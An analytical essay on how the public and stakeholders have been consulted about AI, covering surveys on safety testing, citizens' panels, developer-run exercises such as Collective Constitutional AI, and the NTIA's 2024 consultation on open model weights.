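In the end, 79 per cent favoured the proposal and 20 per cent opposed it. Support was 84 per cent among Republicans, 81 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among independents. When the programme asked the same question in 2024, 81 per cent were in favour.

The first argument for testing convinced 83 per cent of respondents and the first argument against it convinced 60 per cent, so at least 43 per cent found both convincing. Most people evidently saw some force in the objections and supported testing anyway, which makes the result more robust than one from a question with a single sentence of argument. The briefing may have raised support slightly, because its neutral introduction compared the tests with those for new drugs before respondents read either side's case.

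Respondents to Maryland's survey gave a verdict only at the end, so it is unclear how much difference the briefing made. Respondents to AIPI's June 2026 poll had far less to read, yet 77 per cent of those who took a side supported a formal safety review, almost the same share as in Maryland's survey, where hardly anyone is recorded as undecided. The comparison is rough because the two questions covered different kinds of AI and were asked a year apart, but it gives no sign that hearing strong objections makes Americans less likely to support testing.

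The survey did not ask about open weights, and its proposal would cover them only in part. The proposal applies to programs that make important decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, approve medical treatment or offer a job. A developer could publish a general-purpose model without testing it, but a test would be required when a bank used the model to assess borrowers. The tests would check for bias, legal compliance, privacy and resistance to hacking, but not whether the program could help someone build a weapon. People who support such tests have not said that a model should pass them before anyone may download it.

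On another question in the survey, 78 per cent wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use, with the company required to fix any faults and redistribute a corrected version. This fits less well with open release, because the developer of an open-weight model could publish a correction but not make anyone install it.

### What sponsors did with the results

A government sponsored Belgium's panel, but the panel's influence on policy is hard to trace. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* (2024) describes how Belgian and European politicians debated the results with civil society groups and technology companies on 25 May 2024. By then the European Union had adopted its main AI law, the AI Act, and Belgium had five weeks of its presidency left. Press Club Brussels (2024) reported some gaps between the members'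 concerns and the Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. The members had asked decision-makers to follow up on their work but could not require them to do so.

The Swiss organisers had even less to offer, since a university cannot commit a government. They presented the proposals as material for academic, institutional and political debate. In Britain, a non-profit called Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI around the time of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), published about two weeks after the summit, reported that an account of an event on AI and climate change had mentioned the panel, and asked readers for other examples of people using the panel's recommendations. This is early evidence of how the panel was received, but it does not show what its members thought of open models.

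Taiwan came closest to having a commitment to use the results. The Collective Intelligence Project, the organiser, said in advance that they would shape a government-backed ideas competition and enter policy over the following year. That is a stronger commitment than the Belgian or Swiss members received, but it came from the organiser and does not establish what the ministry did.

People who run these exercises know that sponsors can ignore the results, and they generally conclude that the public needs a firmer place in decisions. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies draw on their experience with the British panel to argue that decisions about AI in workplaces and communities must include everyone, not just the privileged few. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that an assembly of stakeholders, not a mini-public,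 called for a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI in the United Kingdom.

A standing assembly could start discussing a decision about weights at once because its members would already be trained. Belgium's organisers took four and a half months to get from the first invitations to the presentation of results, slightly longer than the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in early 2026. If a government sent out invitations on the day a closed model appeared, another developer might publish the weights of an equally capable model before the assembly reported. Even a standing assembly would still need a developer willing to wait for its answer.

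## What AI developers have asked the public

In 2023 OpenAI agreed to be the "committed audience" for a public exercise, which meant it would consider the results and respond to them without committing to follow them. Anthropic and Meta have also worked with outside organisations to gather public views. Most of these exercises were about how a model should behave. OpenAI's best-known request for views on open models went mainly to software developers and its chief executive's followers, and was about which model to publish, not whether to publish one.

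### OpenAI as a committed audience

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise in full. Over two weeks in June 2023, the organisation recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the census by age, gender, income and region. It told them that the process would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. Each participant saw the beginning of a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public", picked the ending they preferred from two options, and moved on to another pair. They could also write endings for other participants to vote on.

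The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought nobody could act on, such as a demand that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". They wanted results that would help developers design evaluations (tests of a model's abilities and risks), so their own statements covered which risks matter, whom AI affects, and who should measure the harm. They did not set out to ask how a developer should release a model.

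The voting took place on All Our Ideas, a free website that Salganik and Levy describe in *Wiki surveys* (2012). They call the method a pairwise wiki survey because respondents help to write it, as Wikipedia's users write its articles. A fixed list of answers can hide what people think. In an experiment they cite, researchers asked people what they valued in a job. When offered five answers, almost everyone chose one of them, but when offered none, nearly 60 per cent gave an answer that was not among the five.

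The simplest way to score a statement is to count its wins. If it appears in 200 pairs and voters prefer it in 120, it scores 60 out of 100. The Collective Intelligence Project describes its "priority score" in roughly these terms, as a ratio of wins to losses. But a statement can do well in such a count by happening to face weak opponents. Salganik and Levy correct for this by estimating a number, θ, for how much each respondent values each statement, including statements the respondent never saw, which they infer partly from other people's votes. A statement's score is then

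s = 100 × Σⱼ Σₖ Φ(θⱼᵢ − θⱼₖ) / [J(K − 1)]

where i is the statement, k stands for each of its rivals in turn, j for each respondent, J is the number of respondents and K the number of statements. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference between two values into a probability. If a respondent values two statements equally, each has a one-half chance of winning, and a larger difference moves the chance towards 0 or 1. The score is therefore the estimated chance, in per cent, that the statement would beat a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen respondent.

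These scores measure priorities, not approval. Suppose a survey has only three statements: that someone tests models before release, that companies protect users' data, and that developers publish their weights. If everyone ranks them in that order, they score 100, 50 and 0, whether people approve of all three or dislike all three. The average is always 50 because each comparison has one winner and one loser. A low score for publishing weights would mean that people cared more about other things on the list, but they might still be in favour of it.

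### What the participants ranked highest

| Statement, in shortened form | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and do not rely on it too much | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| People use AI to help others and not to hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those with access to its development are transparent | 63 |
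| People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model just repeats what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is dangerous, and governments regulate it like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| There are no regulations or disclaimers, and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

Participants wrote all five of the top statements. If authorship made no difference to a statement's ranking, that would happen only about three times in a thousand, so the organisers' list had probably missed some of what people most wanted to say. The participants' statements may also have done well because several combined multiple popular aims or were too general for anyone to dislike.

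The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people want regulation and "categorically reject" an AI "Wild West". The scores support a preference for regulation over no regulation, but the method measures only relative preference, so "categorically" is too strong. The statement demanding that AI be allowed to run wild won about one comparison in five. The statement comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which called for the strictest regulation of any in the table, ranked third from the bottom.

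The organisers sorted the exercise's statements into 15 categories. One of these, "Ecosystem", contained six statements on monopolies, arms races and "the role of open source", and had the seventh-highest average score. A category of nine statements on who should have access to AI and whom it affects came second from bottom. Neither average shows what participants thought of open weights, because each category mixes several subjects. The report does not quote any statement about publishing or withholding weights. An appendix charts average scores for narrower types of concern within each category, but even a score for open source would measure how highly people ranked the subject, not whether they favoured release. An accompanying spreadsheet gives the wording and score of every statement, and without these the exercise cannot support a claim that participants favoured or opposed open release.

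The Collective Intelligence Project's recommendations have consequences for open release, though participants did not vote on them. It advised companies to monitor the effects of their models after deployment, show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use, and share data on what people use the models for. A developer can do little of this for downloaded copies, so one that followed the advice strictly would have a reason to keep its weights private. The organisers noted that information about open-source models might have to come from other sources, such as companies that build applications. They did not ask participants whether they wanted monitoring enough to give up the privacy and independence that a downloaded model offers.

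### The roundtable and OpenAI's reply

Six participants then met OpenAI. The organisers had contacted some of the first volunteers and chosen those who seemed serious and were free to attend, so the six were not a representative sample. The conversation was mostly about dependence on AI. One woman who used ChatGPT every day feared it would weaken people's ability to think critically, as satellite navigation had weakened their ability to find their way.

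Another participant, who was interested enough in AI to volunteer for a meeting with its developers, learned during the discussion that a chatbot does not usually update its weights from its conversations, so he could not "teach" it traits by talking to it. Even this group would have needed some explanation before being asked who should be allowed to download the weights.

In its published reply, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation. It listed work already under way and said it was committed to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations". It did not accept or reject the six recommendations one by one, and it gave no dates. Andresen (2023) had written in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article on OpenAI's forum, that the exercise would inform "model evaluations and release criteria", but OpenAI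 did not announce any change to release criteria in its reply.

OpenAI therefore kept its promise to take part, consider the results and respond. The promise guaranteed participants a hearing and put OpenAI's response on the public record, where critics could compare it with what people had asked for, but it didn't require OpenAI to change anything.

### Writing rules for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar project in which participants had more influence. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained one model on a constitution, a written list of principles, based on the most widely supported proposals, and another on its own constitution for comparison. The model trained on the public's constitution showed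 less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

Here the public's votes were used directly to train an experimental model, not a product. Anthropic said in March 2024 that it had also drawn on this research for a product, adding a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

The format did not allow for views on release. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and demands that training on a constitution could not satisfy. One such demand was that the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. The same rule would have excluded a statement that Anthropic should publish the model's weights, or should never publish them.

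The selection method would also have worked against such a statement. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. This was meant to stop a majority from imposing rules that a minority strongly dislikes. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement with 90 per cent support in the larger group and 30 per cent in the smaller has 70 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3). A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports has the same overall support but scores 0.49.

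To enter the constitution, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, which takes 85 per cent agreement in both groups. In AIPI's May survey, 56 per cent of respondents opposed open-sourcing powerful models. If both groups had agreed at that rate with a statement opposing it, the statement would have scored 0.31, well below the threshold. A chatbot can work without a rule that people disagree about, but leaving out a disputed question about release still has an effect, because the weights stay private until a developer chooses to publish them.

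In *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding "what rules AI systems should follow", within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reports that the winners had difficulties because opinions could change from one day to the next, the people least comfortable with technology were hard to reach, and polarised groups seldom agreed. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to use public input in training and shaping its models' behaviour.

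That team's largest published exercise concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts, on subjects where people disagree about the best response. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may exaggerate how well the Model Spec matched public opinion, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

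OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants did not see the final proposals. The company acknowledged this, and also acknowledged that participants had judged single answers without considering wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. This second limitation would make the method unsuitable for a question about weights, because the main fears about open release concern what many strangers might do with a model over several years, which nobody can judge by comparing four replies to one prompt.

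Meta consulted the public on AI mainly through community forums, which it ran with Stanford University using deliberative polls. In the first forum on generative AI, in October 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should inform and interact with people. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three months earlier, so the forum could not have influenced that decision. It could in principle have informed the release of later Llama models, but the discussion was again about how AI should behave.

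Decisions about behaviour and release are nevertheless connected. In its experiment, Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles, but anyone who holds a model's weights can train it again. If Anthropic had published the weights, a user could have removed the rules that participants had voted for, and another community could have replaced them with rules that suited it better. Whether the public's influence on a model's behaviour lasts therefore depends partly on a release decision, which these exercises did not cover.

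### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's later *Global Dialogues* introduces a series of regular international surveys and discussions. Its first example of a choice that matters to the global public is "how and when to release models". Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes on each round. AI companies, governments and other organisations can submit questions, commission a round on a particular decision, or sign up as committed audiences.

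According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report*, the first pilot asked 1,200 people in 68 countries forty questions. None of the findings the report highlights is about releasing model weights. More than three-quarters of participants said they would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. More than three-quarters also preferred international coordination to each country governing AI separately.

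A supporter of open weights could cite the first result, since a developer that publishes its weights is no longer the only one with the model. But countries could also try to prevent domination by agreeing to restrict the most powerful models, and the second result suggests that participants might have liked that approach. The only comment the report quotes on this point came from a participant who worried about a government with full control over AI and did not mention companies or their weights.

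Developers could fairly easily use Global Dialogues to ask the public about release. The Collective Intelligence Project says an in-person deliberative poll costs $1 million to $2 million and that its pilot was 10 to 100 times cheaper than traditional methods. OpenAI already has links with the project, and an OpenAI researcher moderated the panel at an event for a competition based on Global Dialogues. A company could submit a question to a later round to find out what people in dozens of countries think about publishing a model. The project intends to make its data open, so others could check the question's wording as well as the result.

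### Consultation about open models

When developers have sought outside views on how openly to release models, they have mostly turned to people who know or use the technology. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is an early example. In February 2019 the company published only a small version of the model because it feared people would use the full one to produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied the risks.

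Members of the public contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the largest version of GPT-2, but as research subjects. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from different versions of the model. Participants rated text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the largest. The researchers did not ask them whether OpenAI should publish it. There would have been time to ask, since the staged release lasted almost nine months, about twice as long as Belgium's citizens' panel took from its first invitations to its results.

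Six years later, OpenAI did ask the public a question about an open model. In February 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, ran a poll on the social network X about the company's next open-source project. Users could vote for a small model about as capable as OpenAI's o3-mini, or for the best model that would run on a phone. The o3-mini option won narrowly. OpenAI then invited comments from developers through an online form and at a series of meetings, and in August it published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss. OpenAI said the smaller one performed about as well as o3-mini.

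The published model resembles the winning option, although OpenAI might have built it anyway. This poll was therefore the exercise here most visibly connected to a decision about weights, but it was also among the least representative. Altman's followers are much more interested in AI than most people, and anyone on X could vote. Both options also involved OpenAI publishing a model, so anyone who wanted it to publish neither could only abstain, and the result would not record their objection. The poll was a sensible way to find out what kind of model developers wanted, but it did not test whether the public consented to open release.

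Björkegren's account of how Meta moved Llama from restricted access to open download describes no public consultation. Llama's users could give Meta feedback on a model once they had it, but people who feared the consequences of publishing it had no comparable role.

Openness was missing from the public exercises, but specialists have discussed it at length. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Spisak and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part, after six weeks of preparation. François and colleagues call the process participatory, but participation was by invitation and the list of participants did not include members of the general public.

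The table compares the main exercises by what participants could say about release.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they could say about release |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | They could add a statement about it, subject to moderation |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Nothing, since moderators removed demands that training could not satisfy |
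| Columbia Convening, 2024 | More than 45 specialists | Openness was the main subject |
| Altman's poll, 2025 | Users of X | Which of two open models OpenAI should publish |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Nothing, since they ranked a model's answers |

### Why laboratories ask about behaviour

For *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They asked how companies involved the public in developing AI and what stood in the way. They found only a few limited projects, which gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

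One obstacle was the lack of a specific use to discuss. Interviewees who worked on products found it easier to get clear answers, because they could show people something and ask about it. One interviewee recalled bringing members of the public together to discuss AI models in general terms. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful effect. Rules for a chatbot are more like a product in this respect, since people can read two answers and say which is better. An open-weight model may be used in a clinic, in a game or by a criminal, and its developer can't list all the uses in advance.

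This explains a reluctance to ask about weights, but developers could still ask. A release decision concerns one model on a particular date and has a few distinct options, so it is a more definite subject than "AI models in general". The hard part is describing the consequences fairly, and the Maryland survey did something similar for mandatory testing in about 20 minutes.

Cost and organisation were further obstacles. Few employees had experience of working with the public, and it was often unclear whose job it was. One interviewee said that leading such work put a person at odds with the company's direction. That person might persuade colleagues to change a chatbot's reply about religion, but would find it much harder to reopen a decision the company's business depends on. Another interviewee remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies also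 worried about revealing information to competitors, and a survey about an unreleased model would reveal their plans.

Two interviewees suggested that open-sourcing a model might be a form of participation, because it lets many people get involved. Developers who share this view may see little reason to consult the public before publishing weights. The view has some merit, since a university that downloads a model can study and adapt it without asking permission. But as Groves and colleagues point out, "democratising AI" can mean either wider access to the technology or a share in governing it. Publication gives more power to people with the skill and equipment to use a model, but someone defrauded with that model had no say in its release and does not gain one afterwards.

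The study's sample was small, and every company in it was in North America or Europe. Many interviewees already had an interest in public participation, so the industry as a whole was probably doing even less of it than the study found. The interviews took place before most of the exercises described here. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published their methods and data, which the interviews gave no reason to expect. Laboratories have become more willing to ask the public about AI, mainly on matters where they can adopt the answers they like without changing their business.

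Most of the interviewees thought regulation could give companies a stronger reason to involve the public. Two pointed to the American system for approving medical devices, which they said requires companies to involve patients. Another expected companies to look for a way around any such rule.

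## Government consultations on open weights

In early 2024 the American government asked the public about model weights, while developers have mostly asked how a model should behave. Anyone could respond, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, received 332 written comments. In July it recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. Most of the comments also favoured openness, whereas polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had found at least two opponents of it for every supporter.

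### An open call about model weights

The consultation began with an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the private sector, academia, civil society and "other stakeholders" on the risks and benefits of making the weights of "dual-use foundation models" widely available, and on how the government should respond. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons.

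NTIA published its request in February 2024 and accepted comments for about five weeks, until 27 March. People could respond through a government website, where NTIA would generally post comments unchanged. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025), a study of the consultation, counts 52 questions, including sub-questions. The full list is in NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Many of the questions were technical, such as how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whether "widely available" should mean 10,000 recipients or a million, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread. NTIA also asked what role the government should take in supporting or restricting the availability of model weights.

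In one question, NTIA asked what procedures governments or companies could use to decide how widely to make weights available. It did not ask whether the public should have a part in release decisions, but respondents could have proposed a citizens' assembly or a licensing board in reply.

NTIA's background material somewhat favoured openness. It gave three paragraphs to the benefits of open models and one to the risks, although NTIA then asked slightly more questions about risks than benefits. An uneven introduction probably matters less in a consultation than in a poll, because most people who respond to a consultation already have a view.

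### Who answered

Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 comments by the kind of respondent.

| Respondents | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutions | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business and trade associations | 9 | 3% |
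| Other | 4 | 1% |

Individuals sent about three-quarters of the comments, but they were not a cross-section of the public. Aaronson found that most of those who identified themselves had a direct stake in the subject, for instance as computer scientists, engineers or artists. Very few wrote simply as consumers. About a third of the individuals (81 of 241) were anonymous. Some of these gave a profession, such as teacher or employee of an AI company, but nobody can tell how many of the others worked in the industry. The individuals who commented were fewer than one in a million of the country's roughly 260 million adults.

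Comments also differ too much in kind to count as equal votes. A trade association's submission, which may represent many companies, counts as one comment, and so does a tweet that someone sent in. The Open Technology Institute (2024), which supports open models, filed its own comment and joined 46 other organisations and academics in an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone adding up opinions would have to decide whether to count the appeal once or 47 times, and whether to count the institute twice.

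### Why most comments favoured openness

The only published estimate of the balance of opinion comes from Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a post by Dean Ball, the researcher who later helped AIPI write its question on SB 1047. Ball gave all 332 comments, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus both estimated that about 80 per cent of the comments broadly favoured open-source AI. Ball's own impression was nearer 70 per cent, and he did not check the estimates by hand. He had also submitted a comment and argues for openness in the post, so a careful count by someone else would be better evidence. It is still fairly clear that most comments favoured open-source AI, because Aaronson also found that most respondents supported it while worrying about its risks.

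The contrast with the polls may come partly from how each recorded people's views. Many of the people Ball counted as supporters of openness in Hyperdimensional thought the most advanced models should be closed at first, with similar models becoming open after a delay. A voter with the same opinion could easily have answered no when AIPI asked whether to open-source "powerful" models.

Self-selection probably explains more of the difference. If comments and poll answers came from the same public, the polls would show how much more likely supporters were than opponents to write in. The ratio is

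(c₁ / c₂) ÷ (p₁ / p₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the shares of comments for and against openness, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the public. In AIPI's September 2023 poll, the shares of the public were 23 and 47 per cent. If 70 per cent of comments were in favour and 30 per cent against, supporters were (70/30) ÷ (23/47), or about five times, as likely to comment. With an 80 to 20 split, they were about eight times as likely. The figures from AIPI's May survey, 15 and 56 per cent, give ratios of about nine and fifteen.

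This is only a rough guide, because organisations sent a quarter of the comments and AIPI asked a narrower question than NTIA did.

Aaronson also prints the wording of AIPI's September 2023 question, which matches the May survey's wording, including the definition and both arguments. AIPI therefore probably reused its question, which makes the nine-point rise in opposition between the two polls somewhat more meaningful, though the samples may still have differed.

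The economist Mancur Olson, whom Aaronson cites, argued that people have limited time and so take part only in decisions on the few issues they care about deeply. A company that has built its product on a free model could lose the product if the government restricted weights, so it has good reason to pay an employee to write to NTIA. A person who faces a slightly higher risk of fraud has little reason to spend an evening doing the same, even if millions of such people together have more at stake than the company.

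Organisations have staff who can write long submissions. Databricks, a company that hosts data and AI services, was one of the few respondents to answer every question. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, sent at least 40 pages, about eight of them on freedom of speech. Most people answered only one or two questions, according to Aaronson, and some seemed confused by them.

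NTIA announced its consultation mainly to policy specialists, so it was likely to hear mostly from them and the people who follow them. Alan Davidson, then head of the agency, announced it in a speech to CDT in December 2023 and promoted it at another Washington think tank six days before the deadline. NTIA also held two public events to gather views from policy and technology experts. Aaronson found no sign that the agency tried to reach a broader public, although she points out that it may have done more than it published.

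Copied campaign letters, which can further distort a consultation, do not seem to have been common here, since removing duplicates reduced the total by only six. Commenters could still borrow one another's ideas. At least 17 urged NTIA to focus on marginal risk, the additional risk from publishing weights compared with closed models and with existing tools such as search engines. Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security credited the point to a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, and the civil society groups' joint letter also promoted it. The 17 commenters' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 17 independent analyses would be.

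### What commenters knew that a poll would miss

Responses to a consultation can be informative even if they measure public opinion poorly. NTIA had to advise the president on a technical and legal question, and many of the respondents had relevant expertise.

Opponents of restrictions doubted that they would work. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, urged policymakers to learn from earlier arguments over encryption. It predicted that limits on open models would do little about the risks while slowing innovation and reducing competition. Databricks argued that the benefits outweighed the marginal risks even for the most advanced models. A submission in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* emphasised lower running costs and the needs of users with private information, for example in medicine or in administering government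 benefits.

In a more specific objection, researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that academic laboratories had developed most of the AI tools for designing biological molecules and had published them openly. Many of these laboratories lack the time, money and equipment to run a hosted service. A rule against publishing weights could therefore stop them from sharing their tools at all, while a large company could move its users to its own servers.

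The First Amendment to the American constitution protects freedom of speech, and some courts have applied it to the publication of software. CDT and others argued that it might also protect the publication of weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that followed the consultation, also cites an article by a legal scholar who denies that there is any such general right. If the commenters are right, a court might strike down a ban even if polls found overwhelming support for it.

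Few organisations wanted a ban or severe restrictions. According to Hyperdimensional, almost all of those that did were non-profits concerned with AI safety, and they did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Several respondents who stopped short of a ban still gave reasons for caution. OpenAI wrote that keeping some models on its own servers had let it study and reduce risks it discovered after release, often in ways that would have been impossible if it had published the weights. Anthony Barrett, who commented as an individual, proposed a form of staged release in which developers would begin with secured access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over a sufficient period.

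The Johns Hopkins centre argued that a developer who leaves a dangerous ability out of a model cannot rely on it staying out once other people have the weights. It gave the example of Evo, an AI model for biology. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre did not claim that this had created a weapon.

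NTIA also got a range of answers on how quickly open models catch up. The Center for AI Policy estimated a lag of about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes models, thought the lag had fallen from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta said no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, said the main obstacle for open models was funding, which a handful of wealthy people could withdraw at any time. Several of these conflicting answers came from organisations with an interest in the outcome, but NTIA could examine the reasons behind each one, whereas the average answer from a poll of 1,000 voters would have been of very little use.

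### Monitoring instead of restriction

In its July report, NTIA compared three approaches. The government could restrict the publication of weights, which might keep dangerous models from terrorists and hostile countries. But that would hinder research, could drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries published equally capable models. The government could also leave developers alone or promote openness. This would burden developers least, but would make officials less able to understand new dangers or respond to them. Or the government could monitor models and build the ability to act. NTIA expected this to be expensive for the government and potentially burdensome for small companies, but it would give officials time to gain expertise.

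NTIA recommended monitoring because it considered the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence on particular risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider intervening if a model crossed them. Intervention could include banning the publication of certain models' weights.

The decision depended heavily on marginal risk, which NTIA defined by three conditions. The risk must be greater with published weights than with closed ones, it must be greater than the risk from other technologies or smaller AI models, and it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights that people can already download. For example, if a new open-weight model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but closed chatbots and older open models can write one just as well, the new model's marginal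 risk of fraud is close to zero, and restricting it would not prevent much fraud.

This is a sensible way to judge a restriction, because a restriction can only prevent harm that would not have happened anyway. It also makes any restriction hard to justify. NTIA conceded that risks meeting all three conditions were difficult to assess on current evidence. A series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk even if each model was only slightly more dangerous than the one before. Officials who applied the third condition to one release at a time would miss this, although NTIA said that the existence of unsafe models was no reason to distribute another.

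In an appendix, NTIA used a grid to illustrate how thresholds might work for the risk that someone makes a weapon with AI's help. The grid's axes are how much training the person needs and how easily they can get the materials. If the average adult could make the weapon even though the materials are heavily regulated, the only response listed is to restrict access to the models. If it took a specialised doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government would do nothing. In between, if it took a master's degree and materials sold without legal restrictions, the government could restrict either the models or the materials.

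Specialists are best placed to judge where a model belongs in such a grid. But deciding how much risk should trigger a restriction is partly a matter of values, and NTIA had learned little about what the public would accept. It acknowledged that some people may see an effect of AI as a harm and others as a benefit, and it mentioned broad participation as one way to deal with uncertainty. But it wanted subject specialists to maintain the risk cases.

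The plan also has a timing problem: as NTIA recognised, evidence that a model is too dangerous to publish might appear only after someone has published it. NTIA responded by treating the best closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably gain the same abilities later. It called the lag between them the "policymaking runway". Commenters' estimates for 2024 ranged from about six to 18 months, whereas Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in early 2026. The measures differ, but officials now seem to have less time than most commenters expected.

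NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. The White House's 2026 review plan exempts open models, so it would not provide those tests.

### Whether the comments changed anything

Aaronson compares the consultation to talking to a brick wall. She argues that NTIA informed and consulted people but did little to involve them, and that its final report "barely referred" to their comments. When she tried to ask NTIA staff about this, they agreed to a meeting and then cancelled it.

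The criticism of the report is overstated. NTIA wrote that its findings were "based in large part" on the comments and its other discussions, and it quoted many submissions in the endnotes. One note quotes 17 commenters on marginal risk, and another gives eight replies on the lag between closed and open models. But Aaronson is right that a member of the public would find it hard to learn what NTIA had done with a comment. NTIA did not publish a tally of views or a summary of the main proposals with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. All 17 commenters it quoted on marginal risk were organisations or groups of experts, although individuals had sent most of the comments.

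It is harder to establish whether the submissions changed NTIA's views. In its request, NTIA had already asked how the risks compared with those of closed models and other software, and had written that there were "gradients" of openness. In his speech shortly before the deadline, Davidson said the agency had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk and had been encouraged to hear that openness was a matter of degree. The comments may have given the agency more confidence in these ideas, or helped it to develop them, but both were in the request from the start.

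Of the passages in the submissions, one from Johns Hopkins most closely matches the final recommendation. Johns Hopkins did not ask for export controls on models at the time, but wanted the government to prepare them in case they became necessary. NTIA quoted this passage in its report and reached a similar position on restrictions in general. This suggests that the submission influenced NTIA but does not prove it, because officials could have reached the same compromise themselves. The request for comments contained no draft recommendation, so nobody can compare the agency's position before and after the comments.

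Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had commented in favour of open models, praised the report and said the comment process had informed it. The group got much of what it wanted, so its praise is weak evidence that the process was fair to everyone. Supporters of openness did not get everything they asked for, though. Databricks had asked the government to allow open weights even for the most advanced models, and NTIA agreed only for the present.

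This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because NTIA decided what to recommend and the president did not have to follow its advice. Other consultations may have given participants more influence. For example, the California legislators who held hearings on SB 1047 could amend and pass the bill themselves. NTIA's experience therefore may not generalize to those hearings, the White House's 2025 request for comments on its AI Action Plan, or the European Union's consultations on general-purpose AI.

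The influence of submissions is easier to trace when a government publishes a draft, as the two Chinese ministries that proposed export licences for model weights did. Once they publish final rules, anyone will be able to look for changes. But a change that matches a company's submission might have come from a private meeting, or from officials changing their minds. To settle this, the ministries would have to publish the submissions and explain which ones they had acted on. NTIA took the first step by publishing the submissions it received, which allowed Aaronson and Ball to study who had written and what they wanted.

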